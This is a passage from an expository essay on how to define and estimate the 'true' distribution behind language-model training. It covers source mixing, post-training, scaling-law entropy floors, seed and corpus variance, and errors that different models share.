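which Aboulalaâ calls the pseudo-true parameter. Many settings of the weights can give the same probabilities, so the quantity worth estimating is the distribution $P_{\theta^*}$, the best approximation within the family.

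A toy model shows how far a model's best probability can be from the true one. Suppose the model sees only the last two words of the context, "Australia is". Of the passages containing those words, 10% begin "The capital of" and continue with "Canberra" 80% of the time. The other 90% are about the weather or cricket and never continue with "Canberra". The toy model must give "Canberra" the same probability in all of these passages, and the best value is $0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$. A larger corpus would make the estimate of 0.08 more precise but would not move it towards 0.8.

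This gives a confidence interval a definite meaning. If the process repeatedly produced new corpora of the same size, and the developers trained on each in the same way, a valid 95% interval would contain the best approximation's probability for Canberra in 95% of the repetitions. It could miss the probability under $P^*$ nearly every time, as it would for the toy model. The argument also requires training to find the minimum, which nobody can guarantee for a large network.

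### Source weights

Training text comes from several sources, such as encyclopedias, forums and code. If source $s$ has distribution $P_s$ and makes up a share $w_s$ of the training mix, then the probability of word $v$ after context $c$ is

$$P^*(v \mid c) = \frac{\sum_s w_s\, P_s(c)\, P_s(v \mid c)}{\sum_s w_s\, P_s(c)}$$

Suppose the Australia sentence continues with "Canberra" with probability 0.9 in an encyclopedia and 0.2 in a forum. If the context is equally common in both, an equal mix of the two sources gives $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.55$. A mix with 80% encyclopedia and 20% forum gives $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.76$. The population parameter rises by 21 percentage points even though the text within each source is unchanged. It also depends on how common the context is in each source. If the mix is equal but the context is three times as common in the forum,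 the probability falls from 0.55 to 0.375.

Developers choose the shares largely by how well the resulting models do on tests, so $P^*$ reflects both the writers and the developer's choices. A capable model can partly undo the mixing when the prompt contains clues to its source. For example, a username and a timestamp suggest the forum, so the model can move towards 0.2. The blended number matters most for short prompts without such clues, which are common in chatbot conversations.

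Some linguists would not blend registers, which are varieties of language tied to a situation, such as news reporting or casual conversation. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) argue that no single model can describe human language, because each register has its own pattern of grammar. They had seven open models write texts in five registers and counted 67 grammatical features in each text. They then compared the distance between each model's texts and human ones with the distance between two random subsets of the human texts. Every model was further from the human texts than chance would explain, and the closest model varied by register and was not simply the largest.

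This could reasonably serve as the goodness-of-fit test that Fisher required of anyone proposing a hypothetical population. It can reject a model, but a model that passed would have been checked on only the 67 features. All seven models had also been post-trained, so the difference between their text and human text doesn't necessarily mean that they failed to learn $P^*$.

### How post-training changes the target

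In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, his notes for a public lecture to mathematicians, Geordie Williamson (2026) compares a model fresh from pretraining to a slightly lossy compression of the internet. Such a model is likely to insult or lie roughly as often as the part of the internet it is imitating. Post-training deliberately changes these rates so that they no longer match.

When developers train on demonstrations, they keep the pretraining loss but change the documents. The new target is the distribution of answers that the demonstrators would give to the developers' chosen prompts. This is still a population of texts, though a much smaller one with a different purpose. The finished model usually falls between the pretraining target and this one, because it starts from the pretrained weights and the second round of training is short.

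Training by reward changes the kind of target. A common version maximises the average reward $r$ minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for diverging from the earlier model $P_{\text{ref}}$. The ideal solution for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the earlier model gives Canberra 0.80, and raters' preferences translate into a reward of 1 for Canberra and 0 for anything else. With $\beta = 1$ the new probability is 0.92, and with $\beta = 0.31$ it is 0.99. With no penalty at all it would be 1. These numbers are well defined for anyone who knows the reward and the penalty, but they aren't frequencies in any population of text. An engineer who changes $\beta$ changes the probability while everyone's writing and everyone's preferences stay the same.

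Dividing out the reward factor would in principle recover the 0.80, but the leading laboratories keep many details of post-training secret, as Geordie Williamson notes, and training rarely reaches the ideal solution. Donoho and colleagues record that Eric Xing, at the 2024 town hall, listed fine-tuning and alignment among practices that run counter to what statisticians expect of consistent data use. The next-token probabilities of a deployed chatbot are therefore poor estimates of anything defined by $P^*$ alone.

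### The constant E as a population parameter

A probability for a single context is a narrow parameter. Research on scaling laws offers a much broader one. These laws describe how the loss falls as developers use more weights and more data, usually in the form

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is now the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the reward penalty. Researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, measure each model's loss on held-out documents, and look for the five constants that fit the results best. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. If an unlimited model matched $P^*$ perfectly, the divergence would vanish and $E$ would equal the entropy $H(P^*)$. Geordie Williamson describes it as the entropy of the target distribution,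 and *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) similarly identifies the floor with the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve on a given task.

Nobody observes $E$ directly, and estimates of it have been fragile. The best-known fit comes from the 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind that introduced the model Chinchilla. They put $E$ at 1.69 nats per token, a nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the paper's plots and refitted the curve, which gave about 1.82. The first value corresponds to a perplexity of 5.4 and the second to 6.2. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A value of 6 means that the next token is as hard to predict as the roll of a fair die.)

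The original confidence intervals were also far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that intervals of that width would have required over 600,000 experiments, when the DeepMind team probably ran fewer than 500. They attribute the poor fit to an optimiser that stopped early and to rounding in the published constants. Even a correct interval of this kind has training runs as its sampling units, so it indicates how much $E$ might have changed with another few hundred runs on the same corpus, but not how much it would change with another corpus.

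Any loss that a model achieves is an upper limit on the entropy, because the divergence cannot be negative. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from public models to a floor of 0.593 bits per byte. The best loss among its reference models is 0.638, from the open model Kimi-K2-Base, so the true entropy under those settings should be lower than that, apart from sampling error in the test text. The extrapolation is the only evidence of how much lower, and no experiment supplies a comparable lower limit. If even an unlimited network of the chosen design could not match $P^*$, then $E$ would equal the entropy plus the divergence of the best approximation, and no loss curve could separate the two.

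Those figures apply to contexts of 512 bytes, or roughly 100 English words. Predictions improve with longer context, so the floor should be lower for a model that can read a whole book. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) measured how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the context grows. Different network designs gave consistent rates on the same dataset, which suggests that the rate is a property of the data. It is less clear where the fall ends. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that entropy estimates converge extremely slowly, so patterns seen so far could be effects of limited text length.

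The tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, also affects entropy per token. The same text, with an entropy of 0.6 bits per byte, has 2.4 bits per token if tokens average four bytes and 3.0 if they average five. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) shows a related dependence in a simpler setting without context. If word frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which a few words are very common and most are rare, the entropy can grow without limit as the vocabulary grows. Measuring entropy per byte removes most of the problem within one language, but it helps less between languages because a Russian letter takes two bytes in the standard encoding and an English letter takes one.

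$E$ also varies from corpus to corpus. *Meta-Scaling Laws* (2026) tries to predict $E$ on one corpus from its value on another, and the predictions improve as they account for more of the differences between the two. *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011) points out that entropy is a function of a distribution, not of a text, and expresses doubt that anyone can name the correct distribution for natural language. So $E$ is a usable parameter for a particular weighted corpus, with a stated context length and unit. I think calling it the entropy of natural text claims much more than the fits can support.

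### The case against a true distribution

Some researchers think there is no $P^*$ to estimate. Höltgen and Robert Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, argue that people construct probabilities rather than discover them, at least in social settings. They accept that a true distribution can be a useful idealisation for dice, roulette wheels and other very stable systems. They object to assuming one for predictions about people, such as those involving credit, crime and income.

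Höltgen and Williamson argue that if the true distribution is defined as the set of frequencies in the whole population, it depends on which population one picks. They trained models to predict incomes in the four largest US states, using either census data from 2017 alone or data from 2014 to 2017. The two versions were about equally accurate on people surveyed in 2018, but their predictions differed by at least 10% for around 10% of those people. If there were one true probability for each person, at least one version would have to be wrong about many of them, and the accuracy figures did not show which.

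They also ask what a true probability could mean in a category with very few people. For example, of three people with very high incomes and excellent records, two might happen to default on a loan. The population frequency of default would then be two-thirds, but no sensible bank would want to learn it, because a rule that works well on average should ignore an accident of three cases.

Their alternative is to do learning theory with a finite population. Take an urn of $l + k$ labelled cases, with $k$ at least as large as $l$, and draw $l$ of them for training. Their theorem bounds the share of possible draws in which any rule in the family has an error rate on the remaining cases that differs from its training error by more than $\epsilon$. The bound is

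$$9\,\frac{(2l)^h}{h!}\; e^{-\epsilon^2 l/4}$$

where $h$ measures how flexible the family of rules is. With $h = 10$, 100,000 training cases and $\epsilon = 0.1$, fewer than one draw in $10^{60}$ misleads by that much. The result needs no distribution at all, just counting.

But the theorem only counts the possible draws, so it has to be argued separately that the actual draw was typical. Treating all draws as equally likely would justify this, but Höltgen and Williamson say that this is an additional assumption. It would be hard to defend for a web corpus, which nobody drew at random. The theorem also covers only yes-or-no labels, and for a model family as flexible as a large network, the bound can easily exceed 1, which makes it uninformative.

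Xing doubts the notion of a distribution for a different reason. According to Donoho and colleagues, he suggested that distributions were a way to store knowledge compactly when data and computing power were scarce. With enough of both, the data themselves might be the knowledge, and a program could predict by looking up the most similar past cases. He also questioned the demand for theory, asking whether pouring a glass of water safely 100 times was not sufficient evidence.

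A record of 100 safe pours out of 100 may well be enough for someone who wants a drink, but it is compatible with a spill rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. That calculation assumes that each pour is an independent draw from an unchanging process. Without that assumption, we know only that those 100 pours were safe and have no number for the chance that the next one will spill. Xing's proposal could be right about how to predict well and still leave open how to state a prediction's uncertainty.

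Looking things up also fails for surprisingly short phrases, because they can be missing from the data. When Geordie Williamson was writing his notes, Google found no instances of the three-word phrase "tickled an echidna". A program given this phrase needs some way to identify other phrases that are similar enough to help.

Defenders of $P^*$ tend to claim less for it than critics suppose. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) grants that the true process behind real documents is unknown and that any simple formula for it would be incorrect. $P^*$ is then a name for whatever training moves the model towards. It makes it possible to split the loss into entropy and divergence, and it supplies a target for sentences that don't exist yet. The assumption of a random process is almost literally true when developers shuffle the corpus and set some documents aside for testing, because random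 numbers determine which documents go in each set. But the population in that case is the collected corpus, so the random split doesn't support inferences about future text.

### Copies, dates and one-off sentences

Dependence between documents is a limited problem for $P^*$ if it stays within small groups. Suppose a million documents fall into groups of 50 that borrow from one another, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. The effective sample size is then a million divided by $1 + 49 \times 0.1$, or about 170,000, which is still large. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* uses such dependence to train a model to write one document given a related one, which would be pointless if documents were independent.

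Dependence is harder to handle when it affects all the text. All the pages that name Canberra as Australia's capital go back to one decision by the Australian parliament in 1908. If another run of the process would include another vote, we have observed only one draw and can't estimate how much the draws vary. If the vote is held fixed, $P^*$ describes what people write given the history that happened. This is a narrower superpopulation, and probably the one most researchers have in mind. Researchers who only want to describe existing pages can avoid this question by using a finite population.

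Change over time is about equally bad for both approaches. India overtook China as the most populous country in 2023. Suppose that before then 95% of sentences about the largest population named China, that 30% have done so since, and that 85% of a corpus is from the earlier period. The target is $0.85 \times 0.95 + 0.15 \times 0.30$, or about 0.85, which was not the right figure in any year. The years act like sources with different weights. One could write a separate distribution $P^*_t$ for each date, but then the training text contains no draws from next year's distribution. Anyone who uses a finite population must at least say which years it covers. The process also now includes output from models trained on its earlier text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of newly crawled pages contain AI text.

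Contexts that occur once are where the two approaches differ most. A rule of thumb due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next item will be new as the share of items seen exactly once so far. If someone samples ten million three-word sequences and four million of them occur only once, the next sequence has about a 40% chance of being new. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, applied the rule to a popular web corpus. For sequences of three or more words, the chance of meeting a new one was still substantial after ten million. (Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala later used the same count in a theorem about how often calibrated models must state falsehoods.)

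For a context that occurs once, a finite population gives the following word a probability of 1, which is as useless as the two-thirds in the loan example. $P^*$ allows a sensible value such as 0.3. But observing that context alone can't show whether 0.3 is better than 0.4, since the context may never come up again. Aboulalaâ explains that a network can still produce a number because it maps contexts with similar continuations to nearby points, so what it learns from one carries over to others. The 0.3 then depends on which contexts the network treats as similar, and we can test it only by checking how well many predictions did on average. Höltgen and Williamson also recommend judging predictions by their average performance, so in this respect the two sides differ less in practice than they do over whether $P^*$ exists.

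### Artificial languages with a known distribution

$P^*$ certainly exists when researchers build it themselves. LeBrun and colleagues trained a mid-sized GPT-2, an early OpenAI design, on 1.5 million web sentences and used the resulting model as $P^*$. This let them calculate the exact probability of any sentence sampled from it. They then trained new models on a million sampled sentences and compared the new models' probability estimates with the true probabilities on 500,000 others.

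The new models underestimated the probability of most test sentences. Part of this follows from the algebra above, since the average of $\log P_\theta - \log P^*$ over draws from $P^*$ equals minus the divergence, which can't be positive. The errors were largest for rare sentences. The models gave the missing probability to garbled strings, which the researchers made by randomly swapping, deleting and inserting words. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the error, which then levelled off. The language came from the same kind of network as the one learning it, so some setting of the weights would have reproduced it exactly, and the remaining error must come from limited data and imperfect training.

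Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Transparency at the Source*, built their language from a grammar instead. They extracted 2.5 million weighted rules from 500,000 parsed sentences from books, generated 7.5 million new sentences, and trained small networks on them.

| Task | Lowest possible perplexity | Best network |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next word | 183.1 | 192.8 |
| Fill in a hidden word | 63.9 | 71.1 |

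Taking logarithms of the first row splits the network's loss of 5.26 nats per word into 5.21 for entropy and 0.05 for divergence, so almost all of it was unavoidable. On real text we can measure only the total. The exact floor for next-word prediction was slow to compute, so that row relies on a sample of 1,100 words. The artificial language was less predictable than English. A network trained on the original book sentences reached a perplexity of 115.0, which suggests the grammar had lost some of the clues that real sentences contain.

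These networks were tiny by current standards, and their error rates are weak evidence about today's models. *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling* (2026) reports a similar experiment, with simulated speakers who choose between two forms with known probabilities that vary by context. Training beyond a certain point made a GPT model's estimates worse, apparently because the model began to reproduce the observed frequencies, including their chance variation. The paper notes that its "true probabilities" are true only if speakers choose as though tossing a weighted coin, an assumption that researchers have rarely tested.

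## The models that training could have produced

Running the same program again would have produced slightly different networks in those experiments. The software gives a network random initial weights and then feeds it the documents in a shuffled order. Both the weights and the order depend on a number called the seed. With another seed, a model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.78 instead of 0.80. All the models that one training pipeline could produce form another candidate population. Drawing from it at random is easier than drawing from web pages or the text distribution, but each draw requires an expensive training run.

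### Two units, swapped

Because an engineer can renumber a network's units without changing its output, average weights are a poor description of these models. A very small network shows how poor. It takes one number $x$, passes it through two hidden units and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = a_1 \max(0, w_1 x) + a_2 \max(0, w_2 x)$$

Suppose one run ends with $w_1 = 1$, $a_1 = 2$, $w_2 = -1$ and $a_2 = 5$. Its output is 2 at $x = 1$ and 5 at $x = -1$. Another run ends with the same units in the opposite order, so $w_1 = -1$, $a_1 = 5$, $w_2 = 1$ and $a_2 = 2$. The two networks give the same output for every $x$. If half of all runs end each way, the average of $w_1$ is 0, and a confidence interval for that average narrows around 0 as runs accumulate. But $w_1$ is either 1 or $-1$ in every run, and a network built from the average weights outputs 0 for every input.

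The number of equivalent ways to order the units in a 512-unit layer has more than 1,100 digits. Fixing the order doesn't help much, because doubling $w_1$ and halving $a_1$ also leaves this function unchanged. In textbook theory, the uncertainty about a fitted parameter shrinks predictably as data accumulate. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* points out that such results depend on assumptions that these symmetries violate.

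Outputs don't have this problem. Both small networks give $f(1) = 2$. Likewise, the probability of "Canberra" after a fixed prompt has a definite value in every model, however the model is arranged inside, so it makes sense to average it over runs.

### The mean prediction and its variance

Write $D$ for the corpus, $s$ for the seed and $p(D, s)$ for the probability that the resulting model assigns to a given answer. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, treat the network design and the training procedure as together defining a probability distribution over models. The main parameters of this population are the mean prediction $\mu = E[p(D,s)]$ and the variance $V$ across runs. If both the corpus and the seed vary, the variance has two parts:

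$$V = \underbrace{E_D\big[\text{Var}_s\, p(D,s)\big]}_{\text{seeds, same corpus}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}_D\big(E_s\, p(D,s)\big)}_{\text{different corpora}}$$

Suppose there are only two possible corpora and two seeds. The models trained on the first corpus give "Canberra" probabilities of 0.78 and 0.82, and those trained on the second give 0.70 and 0.74. The mean is 0.76. Seeds contribute a variance of 0.0004 and corpora contribute 0.0016, so the standard deviation across all four models is about 0.045. Someone who had only the first corpus would have estimated a standard deviation of 0.02.

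The average prediction over $R$ independent runs, plus or minus about two standard errors of $\sqrt{V/R}$ each, gives an interval for $\mu$, the pipeline's mean prediction. This interval is very narrow when $R$ is large. A user who talks to one released model may care more about $\sqrt V$, which indicates how much the answer might have differed after another run. Estimating $V$ requires models from at least two runs. Asking one model repeatedly doesn't help, because that measures only the randomness in drawing tokens from fixed weights.

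### Another seed

The direct method is to train $R$ models with different seeds and compute

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} p_r, \qquad \hat V = \frac{1}{R-1}\sum_{r=1}^{R} (p_r - \hat\mu)^2$$

Each term requires a full training run, so most of the evidence comes from small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) assembled ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, all trained on the same 300-billion-token collection. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly consistent across seeds, but individual answers were not. Agreement between seeds was about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On four-option questions with evenly spread answers, two runs with that kappa would choose the same option about 62% of the time. Models this small get many questions wrong, so some of the disagreement probably comes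 from guessing.

Two of the fifty runs, both at the largest size, were outliers with sudden spikes in their loss during training. A random sample of three of the ten runs at that size would have had a 47% chance of including neither. A standard deviation from three runs, a common number in this literature, can therefore miss such outliers. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found one of the two anomalous on a different measure, the kinds of text that had the most influence at each stage of training.

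Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel took five seeds of each model size from the same collection and measured the divergence between their next-token probabilities. The seeds first grew more alike as they learned how common each word is, then diverged sharply as they began to use context, even though their loss kept falling. After about 2,000 of the 143,000 training steps, they slowly converged again, with larger models converging faster. Seeds of the smallest size ended about as far apart as they had started. Predictions were most similar for frequent words and for function words such as "the", while for rare words they ended further apart than at the start. $V$ is therefore likely to be larger for a name like "Canberra" than an average over all tokens would suggest.

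*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) varied the starting weights and the data order, separately and together, in models with 300 million weights. Across five runs, the standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights did and 0.0072 when only the data order did. If the two sources had contributed independently, varying both would have given a standard deviation of about 0.0105. Either source alone seems enough to produce most of the variation, though a standard deviation from five runs is uncertain by about a third.

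Models trained from different seeds can have similar average scores but differ on specific measures. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds gave average test scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, but the estimated effect of the paper's training method on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) reports that a gender-bias score also varied between copies of BERT, an early Google language model, pretrained from different seeds. The researchers trained five pronoun-resolving systems on top of each copy and averaged their scores. These averages varied by about 0.11 around 0.45, compared with the 0.05 expected if the pretraining seed made no difference.

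A system can also keep all $R$ models and answer with their average, $\hat\mu$. This is a deep ensemble, and *probly* (2026) describes the standard recipe as training copies that differ in their starting weights and random batches. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that because the members all learn from the same dataset, they are not statistically independent if that dataset is treated as random. Disagreement among models trained this way therefore estimates only the first part of $V$.

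### Another corpus

Estimating the second part requires varying the training text. The bootstrap does this by resampling the original corpus. If the corpus has $G$ documents, the procedure draws $G$ of them with replacement, trains a model on the result, repeats this $B$ times, and takes the variance of the $B$ predictions. As with Evert's word counts, each draw should take a whole document or source.

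Bootstrapping a corpus suits web text poorly because it reintroduces the duplicates that developers work hard to remove. A resampled corpus leaves out about 37% of the documents and includes many others two or more times. The alternative is to draw separate corpora from a larger collection, but few studies can afford to train on many. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) treats each run as a corpus draw plus a seed, and resamples corpora first and then seeds within them. Its three corpus draws allow only ten distinct resamples at the corpus level, and the paper reports that its intervals have limited precision.

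Krishna (2026), in *Forecasting Corpus-Sampling Disagreement in Masked Text Reconstruction*, measured the effect of the corpus directly. The design used pairs of corpora, A and B, that shared no story, encyclopedia paragraph or news article. One model trained on A and another on B, and both then filled in hidden words in the same 128 passages. Disagreement is the average squared distance between their predictions. Since A and B are independent draws of the same size, both models have the same mean prediction $\mu$, the cross term vanishes, and

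$$E\,\|p_A - p_B\|^2 = E\,\|p_A - \mu\|^2 + E\,\|p_B - \mu\|^2 = 2V$$

Half the average disagreement is therefore the variance across corpora. The networks had 5.2 million weights, and within each pair they shared their starting weights and their seed, so that only the text differed. As a control, Krishna also retrained one model per collection on the same text with a different seed. These are the results for the largest corpora, of about 131,000 tokens each:

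| Collection | Disagreement, different text | Disagreement, different seed only | Improvement over using word frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's stories | 0.0504 | 0.0281 | 20.8% |
| Wikipedia | 0.0344 | 0.0138 | 3.2% |
| News | 0.0112 | 0.0052 | 1.2% |

Changing the seed produced roughly half as much disagreement as changing the text, so an ensemble of models that differed only in seed would have understated the variation considerably. Each collection had only one retraining with a new seed, and the corpora were tiny, so the proportion could be quite different for a commercial model.

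The news models were the most stable and the least useful. A predictor that ignored the context and always gave the same overall word frequencies would have had no disagreement, so a small $V$ is not evidence of accuracy.

When the corpora grew fourfold, disagreement between the networks fell by 73% to 82%, close to the 75% that the usual $1/n$ rule implies. Because the number of training steps was fixed, the networks also made fewer passes over the larger corpora, which may explain part of the fall. For a simpler predictor that counts neighbouring words, the same growth reduced disagreement by only 5% to 40%. This predictor falls back on overall word frequencies when it has rarely seen a context. More text makes its counts less noisy, but also makes the predictor rely on them more, which partly offsets the fall in disagreement.

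### Estimates without full retraining

One way to save money is to let several models share most of their training and separate near the end. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* measured how much disagreement this loses compared with fully independent runs. If the models separate after $b$ of $T$ units of training text, the lost share is about

$$0.857 \left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}$$

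Separating halfway loses 63% of the disagreement, and separating with a tenth of the training left loses about 82%.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs even fewer computing resources because it freezes the pretrained weights and trains only small added matrices. Pairs of LoRA models disagreed a quarter to half as much as pairs that split at the same point but kept training all their weights. Combined with the formula, this result suggests that LoRA pairs disagreed only about 8% to 15% as much as independent runs.

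A Laplace approximation needs just one trained model. It treats the weights as uncertain around their fitted values $\hat\theta$, with a bell-shaped distribution that is narrow in directions where a small change would fit the data much worse. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) gives the version for LoRA weights:

$$\theta \sim \mathcal N(\hat\theta, \Sigma), \qquad \Sigma = (F + \lambda I)^{-1}, \qquad \text{Var}(\text{output}) \approx J\,\Sigma\,J^\top$$

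Here $F$ is the curvature of the fit, $\lambda$ is the precision of the prior, and $J$ measures how strongly the output responds to each weight. For a single weight with $J = 2$ and $F + \lambda = 400$, the variance is $4/400$ and the standard deviation is 0.1. The output is a log-odds score, so one standard deviation either side of a probability of 0.80 gives a range of about 0.78 to 0.82.

Storing the curvature takes a lot of memory. In *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025), the Laplace method did not fit on a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory for a model with 32 billion weights, while the paper's own approximation did. Both methods treat the pretrained weights as known exactly, so the resulting variance comes only from the last, small stage of training and includes none from the web corpus.

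Influence functions address the corpus itself. They start from the jackknife, which leaves out one document at a time and refits the model. *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) notes that nobody can retrain a modern network millions of times, and describes the infinitesimal jackknife, which uses calculus to approximate each refit. If $g$ is the prediction, $\ell_i$ the loss on document $i$, and $H$ the curvature of the average loss over $n$ documents, then

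$$I_i = -\nabla g^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i, \qquad \hat V = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i^2$$

The influence $I_i$ is the rate at which the prediction changes as the weight of document $i$ increases. In the library poll, $I_i$ is a voter's answer minus the average of 0.55, and the formula gives the usual standard error of 0.025. Krishna derived a similar formula for the word-counting predictor, with the source as the unit.

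For a network, $H$ is the difficult part because it has a row and a column for every weight. Because of the rescaling symmetry, it also cannot be inverted without some adjustment. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses a common shortcut called EK-FAC, which approximates the curvature in separate blocks. According to *TiKMiX* (2025), researchers at Anthropic applied EK-FAC to models with 50 billion weights in 2023.

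That work traced outputs back to training documents, and it is less clear whether the scores are accurate enough to estimate a variance. *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (2023) proves that the variance estimate converges to the right value for kernel regression, a simpler method that very wide networks resemble. But in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), EK-FAC performed poorly on a language model with 2.8 billion weights, in a test with only 400 candidate passages. Repeating the calculation with identical settings sometimes gave different results. Influence scores can be checked by retraining, but this is slow and took about 5,700 GPU-hours in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026).

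| Method | Cost beyond one trained model | Largest language model in these studies |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds, including deep ensembles | One full training run per model | 7 billion weights (ten runs, listed by van der Wal and colleagues) |
| New or resampled corpora | One full training run per corpus | 5.2 million (Krishna) |
| Laplace and other low-rank approximations | One fine-tuning run, plus curvature or extra weights | 32 billion |
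| Influence functions | One gradient per document, plus approximate curvature | 50 billion, for tracing documents |

The methods that reach the largest models either leave most of the pipeline unchanged or rely on an approximation that few people have checked.

### Judgement calls

All of these estimates take the pipeline's rules as given. In *Veridical Data Science*, a lecture at the University of Waterloo, the statistician Bin Yu (2025) argues that analysts' decisions are an important source of uncertainty that current practice often badly underestimates. In one of her examples, three groups of students, each working with a doctor, used the same raw data and cleaning guidelines to predict the risk of brain injury in children. Their cleaning choices changed the models' sensitivity (the share of true cases detected) by about 10%, similar to the variation from bootstrap samples.

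Yu proposes making several defensible versions of the cleaned data and fitting several kinds of model to each. The analyst discards combinations that predict badly on held-out data, then bootstraps the rest. The rescaled spread of their predictions gives the interval, which therefore reflects uncertainty from data collection, cleaning and the choice of model.

Filtering a web corpus involves many such decisions. Under the earlier rules for duplicates, the figure for Sydney as Australia's capital was 60% when every copy was kept, 11% with K2-V2's weights, and 2.4% when one copy of each text was kept. Changing the seed would probably affect these numbers far less than changing the rule.

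Calculating a variance from the three figures requires a probability for each rule. With equal probabilities, the mean is 24% and the standard deviation is 25 percentage points. If we exclude the first rule because no competent developer would keep every copy, the mean falls to 7% and the standard deviation to 4 points. Nobody draws filtering rules at random, so no fact about the world determines these probabilities. Yu distinguishes stability analysis, which reports how results change under reasonable alternatives, from uncertainty quantification, which needs a probability distribution over the alternatives. For filtering rules, reporting a range of 2.4% to 60% seems more honest than reporting a standard deviation.

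Screening out bad rules is also harder for text than for brain injuries. A doctor can establish whether a child was injured, but a language model's loss depends on which held-out documents the developers choose. A model will tend to score better on a test set filtered by the same rule as its training data.

The other obstacle is computing time. In one of Yu's image experiments, the full bootstrap took 2,500 minutes, while adding random noise to the weights of a trained network took three minutes and gave only slightly less precise results. No comparable shortcut exists for a new filtering rule, because it changes the training data.

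### Errors that every run shares

Suppose the true value of some probability is $p_0$, and run $r$ gives $p_r = p_0 + b + e_r$, where $b$ is an error common to all runs and $e_r$ varies around zero. The average of $R$ independent runs has an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{V}{R}$$

More runs shrink only the second term. Ten runs of the toy model that gave Canberra 0.08 instead of 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.01 across runs, would give an interval for $\mu$ of about 0.07 to 0.09.

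*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* divides error into a visible part, which shows up as disagreement between models, and an invisible remainder. For one family of models, its fits imply that a tenfold increase in weights reduces disagreement by about 31% and the invisible part by about 42%, so disagreement would make up a larger share of the error in larger models. However, the split depends on a fragile estimate of the entropy of text, and it does not account for falsehoods that writers often repeat.

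Selection errors like those in Meng's identity also belong to $b$, because every seed gets the same selection of pages. Resampling the corpus doesn't remove them, since a page behind a login is missing from every resample. Krishna had a small version of this problem when forecasting disagreement from a separate reference corpus. Contexts missing from the reference corpus added nothing to the forecast, so it was too low.

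Using models from different companies may not solve this problem, because different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after allowing for a shared developer. Some of this agreement must come from the questions themselves. For instance, if the answer key is wrong, two models that give the right answer will be counted as making the same error.

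The practical effect can still be large. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often failed to select it.

Choosing models from different families helps less than one might hope. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both accept the same false claim at the rate

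$$p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

With $p_1 = p_2 = 0.2$, reducing $\rho$ from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the rate of shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used one method of reading models' internal activations and found the same drop in correlation when they paired models across families, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

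These models share more than web data. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models from more than twenty laboratories to pick one answer where many were equally valid. In one category, "oak" made up 95% of all answers. For open models with published intermediate versions, the largest step towards the common answers came during fine-tuning on demonstrations, after pretraining. Pretraining on a new sample of the web might therefore leave much of this agreement in place.

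## The spread of one model's answers

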